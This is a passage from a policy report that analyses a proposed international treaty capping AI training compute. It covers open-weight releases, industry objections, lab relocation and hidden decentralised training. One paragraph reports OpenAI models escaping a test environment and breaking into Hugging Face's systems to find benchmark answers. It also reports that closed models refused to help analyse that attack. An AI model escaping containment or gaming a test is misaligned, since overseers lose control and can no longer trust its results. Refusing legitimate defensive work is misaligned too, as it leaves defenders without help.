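A state that expected public weights to be removed could save copies in advance for less than the price of a few AI chips. Even if all 1,500 models in *The ATOM Report* took up a terabyte each, which few do, they would fit on about 60 large hard drives. Removal therefore does almost nothing to prevent cheating on a compute cap, though it is still worth doing for a model that could help an amateur hurt people.

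#### Defensive preparation

Defences are useful whether or not the treaty binds the attacker. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, a second report from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends that Europe build up safety infrastructure and defensive capabilities against misuse of powerful models it doesn't control. This could mean fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

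Scher and colleagues think defence can't replace a treaty, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders should eventually win, they expect a dangerous period before the repairs are finished. These are good reasons not to rely on defence while models keep improving, but they are weaker once a cap is in force, because the best public models would then improve slowly and defenders would have time to catch up.

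Polls from June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents. That is mildly reassuring, but GLM-5.3 had been public for only about a month by the second poll, and a survey of adults wouldn't detect an attack on a government network.

Defences help least when a government uses a public model to design better training methods, which is the danger that most concerns the treaty's drafters. That government isn't attacking anyone, so defenders have nothing to block.

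### The cost of waiting, and a rush to publish

Every month without a treaty adds to the stock of public weights. *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 21 open models above 10^24 FLOP, six of which came out between July 2025 and mid-February 2026. That is nearly one a month, and the list is incomplete. Releases also come in bursts. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) noted on 30 April that the three leading open-weight models had all come out in the previous week.

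Forecasts also show growth in the number of larger models, including closed ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 23 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and projected 165 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's remark that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude suggests that the second forecast may be too high. Neither forecast counts post-trained versions separately or predicts how many developers will publish their weights.

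The quality of the best public model matters more than the number of models. A treaty that took effect in August 2025 would have left the world with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A treaty now would leave it with Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, the latter of which can build working attacks on a web browser. The same 10^23 FLOP of post-training would therefore start from a much stronger model. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, so a treaty could still allow people to run them. But his definition of catastrophically dangerous also covers any model that someone could modify into a catastrophically dangerous one, and he warns that people may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

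Negotiating a release rule could make matters worse by prompting developers to publish models while it is still legal, much as Barnett thinks governments anticipating a ban might stockpile chips. The MIRI draft has no release rule, but it gives developers a reason to hurry their training, because any model they finish before the treaty takes effect becomes a legacy model that they may keep using.

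Most closed developers would have little reason to join a rush to publish, since they would be giving away models they could still sell access to. Companies that already publish their weights would be more likely to join, and could bring a planned release forward by a few months. A developer might also give away an older closed model that no longer earned much, and an employee who opposed the ban might leak a newer one.

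Governments often make a tax change effective from the day they announce it, so that nobody can avoid it by acting quickly. The parties could similarly apply a release rule to every model whose weights were still private on the day they announced negotiations. The United States could not impose criminal penalties for releases made before the rule became law, because its Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. It could deny a company that had rushed out a model permission for future training runs, but the company might challenge that in court.

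A voluntary freeze would be quicker. The US and Chinese governments could ask the few leading open-weight developers in their countries to postpone major releases during negotiations, perhaps in return for early review of the delayed models. They would need the developers' agreement before Congress began debating a law to enforce the treaty, because the debate would give everyone else months of notice that restrictions were coming.

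## Why do advocates of open weights object, and how strong are their arguments?

Open-weight developers might refuse to postpone their releases, and they would have many allies. When American officials considered restricting Chinese open models in July 2026, much of the technology industry opposed the idea. Most of the objections raised then would also apply to a compute treaty, though a cap on everyone's training would weaken some and considerably strengthen the one about concentrated power.

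### The July 2026 letter

The dispute began when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model, and Bessent threatened sanctions. A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Also on 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut off their access to Chinese models, because a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers.

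Two days later 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Amazon signed later. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, but Anthropic was not among them.

The signatories argue that open weights let universities, public institutions and small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices. They say the resulting competition spreads the gains and keeps customers from being locked into one provider. They also think a model is safer when many researchers can examine it. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but want the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

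Many advocates of open weights have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run their own copies, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms invest in start-ups that can't afford the prices of frontier models. Anthropic has a commercial interest on the other side. The investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's absence to corporate strategy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

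Anthropic's chief executive replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

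Techdirt (2026) objected that the distillation measure adds nothing to safety, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the developer had obtained it. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's list as ordinary regulation, but it doesn't apply to a compute treaty, where distillation lets a developer get more ability out of the permitted amount of training.

The day after Amodei's reply, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. OpenAI had joined the open-weights letter only days earlier. Evidently a company's leaders can support both open weights and a slowdown, though this may become harder when someone has to write a release rule.

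### Who would hold the most capable models?

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that power will be too concentrated if a handful of closed providers dominate American AI. Those providers could influence regulation to keep newcomers out. The industry letter adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect.

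A treaty could make this problem much worse. Today open models trail by months. Suppose a project exempted from the MIRI draft's cap used 10^26 FLOP while everyone else stayed below 10^24. The others would need training methods a hundred times as efficient to match its model, which would take about four years if efficiency tripled annually, or 25 years if a research ban slowed the annual improvement to a factor of 1.2. Only the United States and China would be entitled to see everything the treaty body learned, so everyone else would have to trust those two governments and the companies they chose.

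Publishing the exempted model would close the gap, but it would also give the model to any government with a hidden cluster. Power would still be distributed unevenly, because a country with few chips would get far less use from the same model.

Amodei's main worry is also concentrated power. He fears that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. Anthropic's statement points out that such a government might train a model in secret and give it only to the army and security services, so rules on publication wouldn't affect it. A verified cap on training might prevent the model from being built, and people worried about concentrated power should take this argument for a cap seriously.

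The concentration objection is a persuasive argument for allowing very few exemptions. The parties could also admit observers from other countries to exempted projects and let outsiders use the resulting models through a monitored service. Those measures would not satisfy someone who distrusts both the US and Chinese governments, which could close the service whenever they liked.

### Do researchers and defenders need the weights?

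Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, for instance to examine its internal workings or retrain it. AISI, which has documented the risks of open models in detail, says its own Model Transparency team does such research. *TamperBench* compares safeguards, a comparison that outsiders could hardly have made with closed models.

Advocates often compare open weights to open-source software, where public code lets many people find and repair flaws. The analogy works for accidental faults, since a company with a faulty web server wants the repair. It works badly for misuse, because someone who has downloaded a model that writes malware will keep the old version when a safer one comes out. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. He is especially worried about biology, where an attacker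 might be able to weaponise a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years.

Researchers might lose less under a treaty than they expect. If the cap stopped most new training, the models already public would stay close to the best available, and research on them would remain relevant for years. The serious loss would be access to exempted models and closed legacy models, which most need outside scrutiny. Researchers could study those inside a monitored facility and leave with their results but not the weights. But whoever ran the facility could turn away critics or forbid inconvenient experiments, so an independent panel should decide who gets in.

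Companies responding to a break-in can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception to a closed model's safeguards, so they may need an open model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. It then used a version of the open model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

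This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model under their own control, but weaker evidence that they need the newest one. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier, and a rule restricting new releases would leave it available.

Defenders may benefit more from early access to a better closed model than from open weights. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that if both sides receive the same model at once, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching, so open release at best gives defenders equal access. Anthropic gave selected defenders this sort of head start with Mythos Preview, though the drawback is that Anthropic decided who qualified.

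### Dependence on a supplier

Customers of closed models can lose access suddenly, as they did in June 2026 when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the shutdown as evidence that nobody could rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 per cent. About 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders.

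Anthropic complained that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web compares this complaint with the case for open weights, because in both cases a restriction takes the model away only from people who follow the rules. It also notes the important difference that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, whereas an open-weight developer gives up control.

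The complaint that restrictions penalize rule-followers is strongest against a national ban, because foreign developers can keep training and publishing equivalent models. A treaty that capped training in every country would remove most of its force. Cheats and countries outside the treaty could still train such models, but honest users would no longer be giving up something that everyone else could lawfully build.

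The objection that closed models leave users dependent on developers is harder to answer. A downloaded model keeps working after its developer closes an account, raises prices or receives a government order. A treaty could protect most users by letting developers release the weights of weaker models, because a hospital doesn't need the world's best model to summarise its notes. Users who did need the best would remain dependent. Their contracts could require notice before a shutdown, but the June order shows that a contract gives little protection when a government intervenes.

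### Competition and regulatory capture

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. AISI paired open and closed models of similar ability and compared their costs on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Customers who use only closed models may also benefit if competition from open models makes closed developers charge less, though cheap models help attackers too.

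A low cap would weaken this part of the competition argument. The contest to build better models would largely stop, so publishing weights would do little to speed it up. Companies could still compete on price, speed and the software around a model, but they could do much of that with models that are already public.

The cap would also protect the three or four companies that own closed legacy models from new competitors, because no newcomer could lawfully train an equivalent. Kimi K3.1 Pro would limit what these companies could charge, since it is only a few months behind, but their temporary lead might now last as long as the treaty. To keep the companies from exploiting this protection, the treaty's parties would probably have to regulate prices or require the companies to serve customers on equal terms.

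Critics suspect that some companies want safety rules to protect them from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that the rules could entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain. Techdirt warns that mandatory testing can become expensive paperwork that only the largest firms can manage. Amodei proposes exempting less capable models entirely, which would help most start-ups and universities. For the rest, the treaty body could pay for the tests, since a thorough one costs a few million dollars, which is a small sum for governments but a serious one for a start-up.

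### Would compulsory publication slow the race?

Instead of a release ban, Jake Gold, an engineer who works on AI infrastructure, proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt. Gold (2026) made the proposal in *An open letter to Dario* on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

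Gold believes that compulsory publication is the only way to slow AI by regulation without leading to regulatory capture. He argues that only the frontier companies understand the technology well enough to help write other kinds of rules, which then multiply until nobody else can afford to comply. He doesn't explain how compulsory publication would slow development. Presumably a company that had to give each model away would earn too little from it to pay for the next.

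Gold's law might reduce spending at the frontier, but it would help every developer behind it. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but under Gold's law it could have started from the best model on sale. The exemption for internal models is a bigger flaw. A company could keep its strongest model private and use it for AI research, the use that most worries the drafters of compute treaties. Gold's claim that the law would contain "nothing in it to game or dodge" therefore seems plainly wrong.

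Once a treaty capped training, there would be little left for Gold's law to slow down. The law would also force companies to publish their closed legacy models or stop selling them, and a government cheating on the treaty could download any they published.

Gold does have a point about who writes the rules. A treaty body would probably recruit many of its specialists from the frontier companies, and capability tests would leave those specialists a lot of discretion. A compute threshold is a worse measure of danger than capability tests, but companies have fewer opportunities to shape it in their favour.

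### How much danger does a release add?

Many advocates would accept restrictions if someone showed that open models add substantial danger. In 2023 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton argued that policymakers should judge an open model by its marginal risk rather than by whether anyone could conceivably misuse it. ComplexDiscovery describes their brief as the backbone of the later policy debate.

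In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at that time, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions permanently. It warned that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the missing evidence. It advised the government to set risk thresholds, monitor models against them and consider restrictions if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

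The NTIA also told officials to watch the "policymaking runway", its name for the capability lag, because restrictions work best before an open model catches up. By AISI's estimates, the runway for hacking had shrunk to a few months by July 2026, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

Tests in 2025 mostly supported the advocates. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do in biology with other open models. On most tests, another open model scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. The team didn't apply hostile fine-tuning to the rival models, so the true difference after fine-tuning was probably smaller than it looked.

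The evidence from 2026 is less favorable to advocates of open weights. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed one simulated attack from start to finish, so they concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Weeks later, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a real browser.

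The marginal risk depends on what Kimi K3 is compared with. Four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack, so its ability was not new. But for a release rule, the fair comparison is with the same model offered as a monitored service, because publishing the weights removes the monitoring.

There is still little direct evidence of harm from open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes their added risk as unclear, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing alternatives. Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless rules but waiting may allow serious harm. Waiting is riskier than usual with open weights because a release is permanent.

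A compute treaty needs to measure marginal risk more narrowly, by how much time and computation a release would save a cheating government. Inspectors can estimate this without waiting for an attack. Releasing one of the best closed legacy models could save a small hidden cluster years of training, while releasing a model no better than those already public would save it nothing. By this measure, advocates are right about most ordinary releases but wrong about the best closed models. Some advocates don't believe superintelligence is a realistic danger, so they won't be persuaded by the years saved; they disagree with the cap on training itself.

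### Compromises

*Responsibility follows control*, which firmly supports open weights, argues that the two camps disagree more about when risk justifies a restriction than about whether open models can create risk. Their published positions leave some room for agreement. In biology, for example, *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on laboratory and design tasks, recommends tiered access to some dangerous abilities and universal safeguards against evading the checks on DNA orders.

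| Source | What developers could publish freely | What could face restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry letter | Open models in general, without "premature restrictions" | Uses or models linked to demonstrated harms |
| Amodei | Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities | Any sufficiently capable model, which would need safety tests first |
| NTIA, in 2024 | All models, on the evidence then available | Models whose marginal risks substantially outweigh their benefits |
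| MacCarthy | Models that pass a safety review | Models that fail, which governments would ban |
| *ABC-Bench* | Models without highly dangerous biological abilities | Some of those abilities, through tiered access |

It looks easy to agree that weaker models can be released freely, but harder to agree on what counts as proof that a stronger model is dangerous. The industry letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. If harm can be demonstrated only after someone has been hurt, no release rule can work. But a reproducible test in which a model builds a working attack also demonstrates harm in a sense, and some of the letter's signatories might accept it.

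MacCarthy compares the objection that only criminals would have banned models to the slogan about outlawing guns. He replies that governments ban many things that criminals still obtain, and that a ban applied to hosting sites and cloud companies would at least make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary firms. His argument is convincing for businesses and casual users, but such a ban would do little about a state that kept a copy.

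Developers would also want something in return. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) opposes a prohibition and suggests that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. Treaty parties could adapt this by paying for safe, efficient models below the release threshold. Hedlin also expects the US and China to agree on safety standards more easily if both have leading open-weight models, because each would then give up something comparable.

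Researchers' access to models above the threshold will be harder to settle. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, says adapting the rules for medical databases to AI would take careful new design. Under a compute treaty, researchers would have to work where the weights are held, and so give up the independence that made open weights attractive to them. The parties could reduce this loss by promising to release a restricted model once lawful public models are equally capable. By then, publishing it would barely help a cheating government.

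## Would developers move abroad or train models over the internet?

Companies that objected to a release rule could move to a country outside the treaty. Smaller groups could stay where they are and pool their chips over the ordinary internet, a method called decentralised training. Moving abroad would be hard because a frontier laboratory needs thousands of chips and the treaty's parties would control most of the supply. Decentralised training wastes computation, but volunteers have already used it to train a model with about half the compute that the MIRI draft allows.

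### What a laboratory would have to move

A laboratory needs people, money and chips. If it wants to build on its earlier work, it also needs the weights of its existing models. The MIRI draft controls some of these much more tightly than others:

| What the laboratory needs | Control in the MIRI draft | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The treaty body approves every transfer, and parties normally refuse sales to non-parties | Chips that are already in non-parties |
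| People | Interviews, employment monitoring and penalties for restricted research | Researchers can still emigrate |
| Money | Parties may not fund prohibited research | Investors in non-parties |
| Weights | None on moving them | A drive fits in a pocket |

An American laboratory could not simply ship its data centre to a non-party, since inspectors may watch every transfer and broken chips count as working until destroyed under supervision. Replacing the chips would also be a problem, because AI chips typically last only a few years. But the United States and China don't control the supply alone. ASML is Dutch, and two of the three memory makers that Koopmanschap and Barten name, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. TSMC is in Taiwan, whose disputed status makes it an awkward signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already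 does for its nuclear facilities.

The embargo's main weakness is the chips that are already abroad. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A company with 10,000 of them, less than 0.1% of the total, could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Satellites could detect a data centre of that size, but a country outside the treaty would have no reason to hide it. The embargo therefore works well only if nearly every country with a large data centre joins the treaty or accepts monitoring. A country that took in a laboratory fleeing the treaty would also risk sanctions.

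Researchers are easier to move than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. They quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. The draft doesn't forbid researchers to emigrate, but it holds each party responsible for its share of work split between countries, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

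Governments can still influence citizens who work abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Governments can also pay people to stay. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying leading AI researchers to stay would cost far more.

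A relocated laboratory would need far fewer chips if an employee brought the company's best weights. This is another reason to count any transfer of restricted weights outside monitored facilities as a release.

### What earlier relocations suggest

US controls on encryption software are the obvious example of an export rule that failed to keep a technology at home. The United States classed encryption software as a weapon until 1996 and restricted exports of strong commercial products until 2000. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and people abroad were soon using it. Supporters later exported the source code legally as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into software. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption written there. The same year, researchers at George Washington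 University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

RSA needed little more than programmers and ordinary computers in Australia, because encryption code requires no scarce hardware. A finished AI model is similar, since anyone can copy the file and run it on chips they already have, but training a new frontier model does require scarce hardware. The encryption rules also left foreign competitors free to sell what American companies couldn't, whereas a compute treaty would try to bind those competitors too.

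Bitcoin mining is a better comparison for training because it uses specialised chips. China had nearly half of the network's computing power in April 2021, shortly before its government banned mining. Many miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. The network had lost about half its power by July but recovered by the end of the year. Other miners seem to have stayed and hidden, since by September the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance again placed about a fifth of the network in China. The ban moved most of the hardware within months, partly because other countries welcomed it and China let it leave. The MIRI draft would block such exports, but some owners would probably hide their chips instead, as some miners seem to have done.

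The start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It had little hardware to move because it had built its AI agent on top of other companies' models. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, the Chinese government began to examine whether the deal complied with export-control rules. Companies that only adapt public weights could leave a treaty country about as easily as Manus left China. A company that trains large models from scratch would find it much harder to leave, unless a data centre was already available in a country outside the treaty.

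### How training over slow links works

After every batch of training data, chips in a data centre exchange corrections to the model over very fast cables. Ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method in which sites exchange data much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps. The sites then average their changes and start the next round from the same model. In the original experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

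Later methods also shrink the updates that sites send, mostly by leaving out small changes and rounding the rest. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, together these would reduce 5,000 years of communication to roughly 14 months. Participants in the run computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

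The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The loss grows as more sites join. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

The start-up Pluralis Research splits the model between participants, so each holds only some of its layers. This lets people contribute consumer graphics cards without enough memory for the whole model.

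### The largest community runs

Two American companies, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models over the internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with participants it had approved. Nous Research followed with Consilience, which it called the largest distributed pre-training run ever by both model size and amount of data. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research says it has since moved from proving that the method works to training more useful models, several at a time. The training runs for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were more open, since anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join.

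| Run | Organiser | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Share of the 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 6% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 48% |
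| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines | 3% |

None of these runs would have broken the MIRI draft's cap, but all four were large enough to need the inspectors' approval. Covenant-72B used about a 140th of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. That is impressive for strangers sharing chips over the internet, but years behind the frontier.

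The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each volunteer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have the capacity of about 18 H100s, so each volunteer would have had to declare its chips under the MIRI draft. Pluralis-8B relied mainly on consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran for 40 days at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

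Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If that growth had continued, volunteers would have passed 10^24 FLOP within months of Covenant-72B. But Pluralis-8B, four months later, used about a twentieth as much compute as Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans for a far larger successor to Covenant-72B on the same network, which had just been through a governance crisis.

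Past volunteer projects suggest that decentralised training runs could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, had enough power to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up with the frontier this decade, but if a treaty froze the frontier at 10^24 FLOP, volunteers would only need to double their largest run to reach it.

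Open projects don't necessarily want to train over the internet, either. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its code, data and training records as it goes. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), Marin's latest model has 535 billion weights and should take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is more than five times as much as Covenant-72B took. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the model is training on 11 conventional Nvidia systems, with computing power donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The run would break the MIRI cap, but inspectors would almost certainly detect it.

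### Could anyone hide such a network?

An open project has to recruit in public. Covenant-72B recorded its participants' identifiers on a blockchain, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis had a public dashboard and a central service that admitted new machines. A government that wanted to stop either project would know whom to contact. Some contributors might continue illegally, but a project that can't advertise would struggle to attract hundreds of them.

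A government building a secret network could buy the chips itself and assign trusted staff. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a well-funded developer of this kind. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, assumes that each site stays within the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared chips. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, the developer has about two years, and the authorities are actively searching. The cheapest networks in the simulation look like this:

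| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one efficient cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every compute threshold now in force or proposed, although the paper considers thresholds only up to 10^26 FLOP and some other drafts set caps of 10^27. For the MIRI cap, this conclusion depends little on new training methods, since a single undeclared set of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years. Decentralised methods matter more at 10^25, where they cost about three times as much as a single cluster but are still cheap for a government. At 10^26, the developer would spend billions of dollars and lose about four-fifths of the benefit of its computation.

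The larger figures are uncertain. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. With more cautious assumptions, the useful compute of a network of 2,000 sites falls by about half. The simulation also assumes that the developer has plenty of good training data and that every site finishes its work on time. But Covenant-72B did better than the simulator originally predicted.

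#### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The original MIRI draft defined a covered cluster only by its computing speed. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a site could stay below the limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. It could train a much larger model, which makes a decentralised network more efficient. MIRI closed this gap in April 2026 by adding a memory limit.

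Under the new limit, the largest model that fits at one undeclared site falls from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The developer can train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split a larger one between sites and lose accuracy when the sites exchange data. Rahman's paper lowers MIRI's earlier estimate of the extra cost to roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would raise the $31 million in the table to about $46 million. For a government, needing five times as many sites is a bigger obstacle than the extra money, because each site needs staff who could reveal the project and equipment that inspectors could find.

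#### Which countermeasures would work?

Rahman rates several countermeasures separately against states and against everyone else:

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

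No measure is rated highly against a state. The medium rating for inspections seems too high for the United States and China, since either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A chip registry is probably the best defence, because a decentralised network needs more chips than a single cluster. But the location checks need features that existing chips don't have.

Private companies would find it harder than governments to hide their spending. Rahman estimates that a secret training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about $441 million of hardware. Financial investigators should notice purchases of that size in a market economy, but they would be less likely to trace them in a government's secret budget.

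MIRI argues that someone would report a network of tens of thousands of sites. That is persuasive for runs well beyond 10^26 FLOP, but by Rahman's figures a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only dozens of sites, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit. A security service could probably staff that many sites with people it trusted.

Few governments would have much reason to build such a network just to reach 10^25 FLOP, because they can already download strong models. But they might want one to improve a downloaded model. Rahman notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread over slow links than pre-training is. Prime Intellect has already post-trained a public model of 32 billion weights with help from more than 800 machines, which mostly generated attempts at problems. Publishing a closed legacy model would therefore help a government with many small hidden sites as well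 as one with a single hidden cluster.

### Should a treaty ban research on decentralised training?

The MIRI draft restricts research into decentralised methods that "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" and into methods designed to evade its compute thresholds. The treaty body would class each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the treaty body review it. Nobody could conduct prohibited research, and the parties could not fund, teach or publish it.

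Banning methods designed for evasion affects few legitimate researchers, but banning every method that someone else might use for evasion affects many more. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta study decentralised training partly to reuse old hardware and to keep working when machines fail. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run, for example, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Large companies also want to link distant data centres because no single place can supply enough electricity. Hospitals use a related technique, federated learning, to train models together without sharing patients' records.

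The draft protects some of this work. Medical research is exempt if it doesn't advance general abilities, and the treaty body could class research on hardware failures as controlled. But a researcher would have to wait for that decision to know whether a paper was legal. A broad reading might cover Rahman's public simulator, which estimates how well secret networks would train, although it is meant to help enforce the treaty.

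A research ban also comes too late to remove the methods that already work. DiLoCo has been public since 2023, and Pluralis has published its code. If Rahman is right, these methods are good enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A ban could still prevent improvements that would make 10^26 FLOP affordable, but it would be difficult to enforce. MIRI has a separate paper on nearly thirty mechanisms that might help verify research restrictions. These would be particularly hard to apply to decentralised training, because a small team can develop a new method on a few chips.

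Proving that a method works at scale takes many more chips, and the draft already controls those experiments. Inspectors could have refused all four community runs for using unlisted techniques, without a ban on research papers. Large demonstrations can matter more than the theory behind them. Rahman's simulator assumed by default that sites could compress their updates 16-fold, and Rahman raised the figure to 150-fold after Covenant-72B. The treaty body could therefore leave most small-scale research legal, prohibit work designed for evasion, and keep new decentralised methods off the approved list for large runs.

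## Could permission to release weaker models persuade states to join?

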